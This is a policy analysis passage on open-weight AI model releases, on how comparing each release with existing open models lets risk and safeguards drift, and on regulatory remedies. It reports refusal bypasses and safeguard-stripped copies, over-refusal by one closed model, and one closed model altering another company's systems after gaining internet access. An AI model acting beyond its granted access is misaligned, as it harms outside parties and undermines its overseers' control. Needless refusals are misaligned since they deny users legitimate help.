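General ability is rising quickly as well. Amazon (2026) released an open model called Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open models on software tasks that Amazon keeps out of its training data. Ergo scored 65.4, which was 6.8 points above the best open rival, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.6), and 21.1 points above GLM-5.3 (44.3), which was just over three months old. These are Amazon's own tests of useful work, and a model that writes better software may not improve as much at helping attackers. Still, if dangerous abilities improve in a similar way, comparing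 each release with its latest rival will show a much smaller increase than comparing it with a model from a few months earlier.

None of this establishes that actual harm has risen, because the evidence is about what open models can do in tests.

### The safeguards on gpt-oss and Inkling

The developers that used existing open models as a baseline for risk are the most likely to have used them as an excuse for weak safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have done so. Less protected open models were already available, and many had uncensored versions, but OpenAI still removed harmful material from gpt-oss's training data. It focused on hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had developed for its closed model GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the data it used from several other biology datasets, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick it.

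As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions about biological weapons because it refused to answer. The rival open models also refused until OpenAI's testers bypassed their safeguards. Gpt-oss did not refuse any tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which used ordinary hacking puzzles.

It is less clear that the changes to the data made gpt-oss less dangerous. OpenAI compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biology data. OpenAI expected o4-mini, once trained to stop refusing, to do better on biology tests, but the two models performed about equally well. This may be because the remaining data still contained most of what the tests required, or because a model good at general reasoning can work out many of the answers. OpenAI did not test whether an attacker could gain anything by training gpt-oss on the material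 it had filtered out.

The refusals did not last long outside OpenAI either. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed appeared after the release. OpenAI's precautions are therefore good evidence against the claim that developers stop bothering with safeguards once weaker models exist, but much weaker evidence on whether the safeguards reduced the total risk.

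Thinking Machines published scores that directly compare Inkling with other open models on two sets of safety tests. FORTRESS includes harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals, along with harmless requests that test whether the model refuses too much. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Open model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
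|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

Inkling has the highest score of the open models on harmful FORTRESS requests, though its lead over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is too small to mean much. Its score is more than twice that of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On StrongREJECT, it is in the middle of a very narrow range of scores. Two of the three closed models scored higher than Inkling on harmful FORTRESS requests, Claude Fable 5 with 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 82.4%. But Claude scored only 55.1% on the harmless requests, because its caution also led it to refuse many honest users.

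Two results do not fit a general decline in safeguards. Thinking Machines reached 78%, far more than it needed to match the least protected popular model, and Moonshot's scores rose between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

A model can be good at refusing the kinds of request in a public test and still help with a long technical task. GLM-5.2 scored 71.3% on harmful FORTRESS requests, but SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Inkling's lead may therefore not carry over to the misuse that matters most.

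Thinking Machines' model card also contains a hint of the reasoning that critics worry about. The company acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, calls this "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model", and recommends that businesses add their own filters. The advice is sensible, but the comparison implies that a weakness is acceptable because it is common. It is also a little misleading, since the open models in the company's own table range from 36% to 78%. Developers would have little reason to fix their models' weaknesses if they all described them this way.

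### Other reasons why capability spreads

Even if each release makes the next more likely, the baseline may have little to do with it. Companies also publish open models to win customers. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, Thinking Machines is betting that businesses want customisable AI more than the most capable general model. Amazon says its customers asked for open weights because they wanted control over their AI.

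Competition with China is another motive. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), an AFP report published in Khaleej Times, says that cheap and capable Chinese open models had spurred American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which increased demand for European models, including Mistral's.

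Some developers also favour openness on principle. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that the future is safest when power is balanced, and that an extreme concentration of power would be dangerous. Someone who believes this would want to publish capable models even if rivals had not.

An open release can make the next one easier to build as well as easier to justify. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. It could have used the same data even if it had judged Inkling against a fixed baseline.

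Progress in closed models may explain much of the rest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones. If open developers are reproducing abilities that closed developers have already shown to be possible, open capabilities would keep rising even if nobody used the existing-model baseline. But the lag alone doesn't show that the baseline has had no effect, because developers who judged their releases by a fixed limit might have held some models back, and the lag might now be longer.

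Standards can also fall for a good reason. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models. Part of that change probably happened because people learned that text generators of GPT-2's ability were less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. In a ratchet, developers become more lenient because of what others have released, even though the danger is as great as they first thought.

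If companies release models mainly to win customers, persuading them to report risks against a different baseline would change what readers know about those risks but might prevent few releases. A binding limit could still stop the release of a dangerous model, whatever the developer's motive.

### What would show that the baseline caused a release

The clearest evidence that each release lowers the bar for the next would be a case where a developer judged a finished model too dangerous to publish, then released it without making it any safer after a rival published a comparable one. Dated records of both decisions would be much more convincing than an explanation written afterwards, because a company that wanted to publish anyway could cite the rival's model as its reason.

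The gpt-oss assessment is the closest example of one release lowering the bar for the next, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment and strengthened OpenAI's case for release. But OpenAI has not said that it would have withheld gpt-oss without them, and its finding that the model was below its High capability threshold might have been enough to justify release. OpenAI also delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, so the new models were not the only thing that changed before it published.

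Comparing developers could also help. The release of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 sharply raised the baseline for cybersecurity. If the baseline drives releases, companies that compare their models with existing open ones should become noticeably more willing to publish models with strong hacking ability, while companies that use a fixed limit should not. If both groups publish more such models, competition is a better explanation. There were too few releases in autumn 2026 to tell. Mistral Large 4 came out about two months after GLM-5.3 and scored 51% on an index of cybersecurity ability, but this looks like a commercial choice, because Mistral advertises the ability as help for defenders and says other laboratories neglect the field.

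To show that one release lowers the bar for safeguards in the next, researchers would need to find developers that stopped filtering data or training refusals after a less protected model appeared. They would also have to rule out other reasons for the change, such as evidence that the safeguard did not work. For example, if OpenAI left the biology data filter out of its next open model, it might be responding to rivals, or it might have concluded from the o4-mini comparison that the filter achieved little.

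Meta may provide a cleaner test. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, proprietary. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, referred to security and performance. That plan counts against the idea that a company publishes whatever its rivals' releases allow, although keeping Muse Wonder closed also protects Meta's income from it. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model and Meta then releases Muse Wonder unchanged, citing that rival, the baseline will have visibly affected Meta's decision. If Meta instead waits until it has safeguards that hold up after the weights are public, it will have kept to its own standard despite the change in the baseline.

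## Rules proposed to stop the baseline from drifting

Nobody can recall an open model, so a rule to keep the baseline from drifting has to apply to new releases. Some proposals limit the total risk that all releases add, or restrict which existing models a developer may use for comparison. Others have developers open a model gradually, so that defenders can prepare. All of these proposals have drawbacks and become harder to apply when some developers ignore them.

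### A cap on total added risk

The most direct cure for risk creep would be a budget that all developers share. Let S₀ be the tools available on a chosen starting date, S the tools available now, and C the largest increase in risk that a regulator will allow. The unspent part of the budget is

C − [R(S) − R(S₀)],

and a developer may publish a model only if it adds no more than that. In the earlier example, a starting rate of 1% and a limit of 4% give a budget of three points, which six releases of half a point use up. The cap stops the total from climbing, but developers could still drop any safeguard that makes no difference to the total.

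A risk budget would not reset each January like a yearly pollution limit, because open models stay available. It would recover only if defences improved. If developers could draw on it first come, first served, they would have a reason to rush their releases. A regulator could instead allocate shares in advance, but it would then have to decide who deserved one.

A developer not bound by the rule could also use up the whole budget with one release. Everyone who obeyed the rule would then have to stop publishing, including companies whose models only duplicated that developer's. The regulator could allow duplicates, but it would then also let through small increases that tests miss.

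One remedy is to compare each new model with the open models available at the starting date, as well as with its latest rival. Open weights make this fairly easy, since a tester can keep a copy of gpt-oss from 2025 and run it again years later. With success rates near 4% and 500 attempts per model, one direct comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Adding up twelve comparisons between successive models would widen the margin to about 8.4 points, nearly three times the whole budget. Reducing the direct comparison's margin to half a point would still take about 11,800 attempts with each model.

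Nobody is responsible for capping the risk that builds up across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this build-up as an unsolved problem for developers, independent evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations, but does not propose a cap. It also finds no settled way to combine very different dangers into one total, so a regulator would probably need a separate cap for each kind of attack.

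Aviation and nuclear power have strict limits, but these apply to the rate of harm rather than the total. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. If the number of flights or plants doubles, the number of deaths allowed also doubles. The more useful precedent is that the US aviation regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable rate.

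Government institutes could do the measuring, since Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test open models after release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want such institutes to lead work on risk thresholds. They suggest that the institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, which hold classified data. They also warn that national institutes have quite different priorities, so a shared cap would need more agreement among them than existed in 2025.

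### The EU's conditions for a reference model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, restricts which models can be used for comparison. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

A company that signs can skip some work on a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions. A reference model has to meet all three of these:

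- It reached the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the EU's AI Office.
- The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", including its capabilities and safety measures.
- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

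The new model then has to meet three more:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario".
- The model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.
- There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

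The company must also allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for gaps in its information and errors in its tests. In return, it need not hire outside evaluators. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it also need not update its report every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework and report either. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

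These conditions stop a careless release from making the comparison easier for everyone else. In the earlier example, a careful company justified releasing its model by comparing it with a careless rival's untested one. Under the Code, it could not use the untested model as its reference, because nobody had determined that the model's risks were acceptable. European railway rules work similarly. The drawback is that the careful company must pay for a full assessment, and perhaps withhold its model, even though publishing it might not have helped any attacker.

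An open model that meets the conditions can serve as a reference, and a rival can download its parameters. But the rival may lack other information it needs, such as how the developer trained the model.

The rule still leaves some room for drift. A model already on the market in July 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, meets the first condition without any assessment, though evidence that its risks were unacceptable would disqualify it. Companies may also disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially raise the risk. The Code seems to keep these increases from adding up from one reference model to the next, because a newer reference model must have gone through the full assessment, and a model that relied on the exemption has skipped part of it.

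### Commitment 6

The Code is much looser about protecting models from theft. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security requirements if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters are "publicly available for download".

The Code exempts a closed model from its security requirements only if the model is weaker than the best open one. The open model does not have to be safe, and its developer need not have tested it. Each stronger open release therefore exempts more closed models, even if its developer ignores the Code.

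The exemption makes sense only if the open model is better at everything dangerous, but the sentence doesn't specify which capabilities count. A model that is worse than GLM-5.3 at most tasks might be better at answering questions about pathogens. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing serious risks, so the AI Office could reasonably object to an exemption in that case. The exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess how people could misuse its model.

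A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the AI Act and show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, though it may struggle to enforce them against a developer with no business in Europe.

The reports that signatories send could also help measure cumulative risk. They contain test results, risk estimates and information about any change a model makes to the wider risk landscape. In 2025, however, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter said it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated unit and an expansion of the AI safety staff to 100.

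### Tiers of openness

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as organizations like UK Biobank vet the people who use their medical records. Others could use the model in a "sandbox" without getting its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

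The proposed thresholds would depend on what a model could do in specific threat scenarios, so a rival's release would not relax them. This would prevent risk creep and stop developers from using weaker rivals as an excuse. Honest users would lose the privacy and independence of running a restricted model themselves, and developers would have to vet people and maintain the system. The proposal leaves the thresholds for others to set, so nobody can yet say which models it would have restricted.

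The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues instead adjusts the precautions taken before an open release according to how the model compares with the best closed models. That baseline also moves. The table illustrates this with invented scores on a test of dangerous ability, using the same open model throughout.

| When the developer publishes | Open model | Best closed model | Precautions |
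|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 55 | Most intensive testing, outside audit, continuous monitoring |
| June | 60 | 60 | Standardised evaluation |
| December | 60 | 80 | Lighter measures |

Waiting eleven months lets the developer avoid most of the scrutiny without making the model safer. Closed models set this baseline, so a careless open developer cannot easily move it, but it still moves as closed models improve. Since leading open models trail closed ones by some months, even the most dangerous open model yet published could count as below the frontier. The framework does not specify whether a gap like GLM-5.3's four months counts as "parity" or "well below".

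The framework partly guards against drift by setting separate "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons, which determine whether the developer should suspend a release. The comparison with closed models mainly determines how closely people examine it. Below the red lines, a developer may publish a low-risk model fully and should restrict or stage the release of a riskier one. Tse and colleagues also want stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and regular reviews of whether small increases have added up. Fixed red lines could stop the drift, but only if testers notice when a model crosses one, which is less likely after lighter testing.

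The framework also lets a threshold change with society's ability to withstand harm. Better screening of DNA orders, for instance, might make a given model safe enough to publish. Because screening reduces the danger, it is a better reason to relax a threshold than a rival's release of another dangerous model.

Both proposals are voluntary. Tse and colleagues rely on hosting sites to check users' identities and monitor use when developers can't, but they acknowledge that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

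### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer widen access to a powerful model in stages. A small group would use it first on the developer's servers, followed by the public, under monitoring. Approved defenders could also fine-tune the hosted model to build protective tools, and approved safety researchers could examine its inner workings. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it, and until then could watch for misuse and revoke users' access.

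Giving defenders access to a model before its weights are released gives defences time to catch up. Suppose that publishing a model today would raise an attack's success rate by 0.5 points, but defenders with early access could cut the rate by 0.3 points before release. The net increase would then be 0.2 points. The benefit is probably smaller in biology, where defences take longer.

Honest users have to wait for a model they can run privately, and the company has to pay for hosting and monitoring. Thinking Machines offers a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it also has a commercial interest in one of the stages.

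The company acknowledges that it has not yet written the most important rules: what evidence justifies the next stage, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. These gaps matter for the ratchet because, if a competitor published an equally capable open model halfway through, a company that judged added risk as Thinking Machines did for Inkling would have a good case for skipping the remaining stages. Staging would slow the decline, but a rival that ignored it could still end the delay. A rule could prevent this by requiring evidence about defences before any release, whatever competitors had published.

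Z.AI, which co-wrote the November framework, used a form of staged release for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let approved security partners test the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights last. The planned two-week delay gave defenders little time.

### Matching the current standard

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a lighter approach, in which developers commit to "maintaining safety standards as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline". They would also share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to know the baseline. This addresses the race to the bottom, since no participant could fall below the current standard. It would do little about risk creep, because models can become more dangerous while their safeguards stay the same.

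It also depends on what "current" means. In the earlier example, company A scores 90, B scores 80, and C, which ignores the rule, scores 40.

| What counts as the current standard | What the rule allows A and B |
|---|---|
| The strongest safeguards | A stays at 90 and B must rise to 90 |
| The middle score | A may fall to 80 and B stays at 80 |
| The average | Both may fall in turns, towards 40 |
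| The weakest safeguards | Both may fall to 40 immediately |

The average starts at 70 but drops each time A or B lowers its safeguards to match, so C eventually pulls both down. The middle score holds as long as most companies follow the rule. The Forum does not choose among these definitions.

Sharing information would help even without a precise standard, because companies would be less likely to weaken their safeguards after underestimating a rival's. If they shared it only privately, though, outsiders could not check whether the standard had fallen. The rule also suits closed models better, since few safeguards still work once a model's weights are published.

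### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models in 2026. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. The administration disclosed little about the review, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the exclusion still applied in December.

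MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. He wants Congress to make it permanent and compulsory and extend it to open models. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems after a testing mistake gave it internet access. He argues that Meta should be required to test the next version just as rigorously if it plans to publish the weights. Meta published an open Muse Spark model in October after assessing it under its own framework.

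The government has already used export controls on closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a 12 June order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

A company could not comply in that way after publishing a model's weights, because it would no longer control the copies. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could control the weights before publication, or the chips and rented computers that people need to run the largest models. Controls on hardware would work less well for a small model such as Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer.

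MacCarthy also proposes that the government bar hosting sites and American cloud companies from offering models that fail a safety review. This would keep many casual users from getting those models. But he overstates the effect when he says criminals would have to use such services, since people who already have copies can pass them on directly.

Tse and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has instead recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and list prohibited uses. A warning does not stop someone who intends to cause harm, and the recommendations, as reported, do not limit which models a developer may publish.

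### Whether partial rules help

Opponents argue that a national rule restrains only those who obey it, so it would hurt only honest users if foreign developers kept publishing equally capable models. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread worldwide within minutes and "a US ban would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".

The best reply is that this assumes the foreign models are as good as the American one. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly. An American company holds back a model that would give them an 8% success rate, while the best foreign open model gives them 4% and takes six months to catch up. Holding the model back prevents 20 successful attacks in that time (500 × (8% − 4%)). It would prevent only 2.5 if the American model gave attackers a 4.5% success rate, and none if the foreign model were already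 better.

A rule that covers only some developers helps most when it covers those with the most capable open models. In September 2026 the most capable open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, so a rule on American developers would have had little effect on attackers who could use that model. If Amazon's Ergo leads GLM-5.3 in hacking as clearly as it does on Amazon's own software tests, the rule would matter more now. Such a rule could also slow foreign developers who train on data from American open models.

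MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which he says makes people safer even though some criminals ignore it. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a gun, can be copied almost for free. His comparison with child sexual abuse images is closer, since governments ban those files even though they can't remove every copy. But each image a site removes reduces harm, while removing most copies of a model may not, because an attacker may need only one.

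His argument about bargaining is stronger. If the United States required every model sold there to pass a safety review, foreign developers would have a commercial reason to comply, and China would have more reason to negotiate. Washington gives up that leverage by exempting open models. The leverage would have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and does not depend on American customers.

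As Amodei argues, China may also have its own reasons to cooperate. In September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Z.AI has since signed a framework under which developers should suspend the release of models that cross a red line. The first real test will come when a Chinese developer has such a model ready before any foreign rival has released an equivalent.
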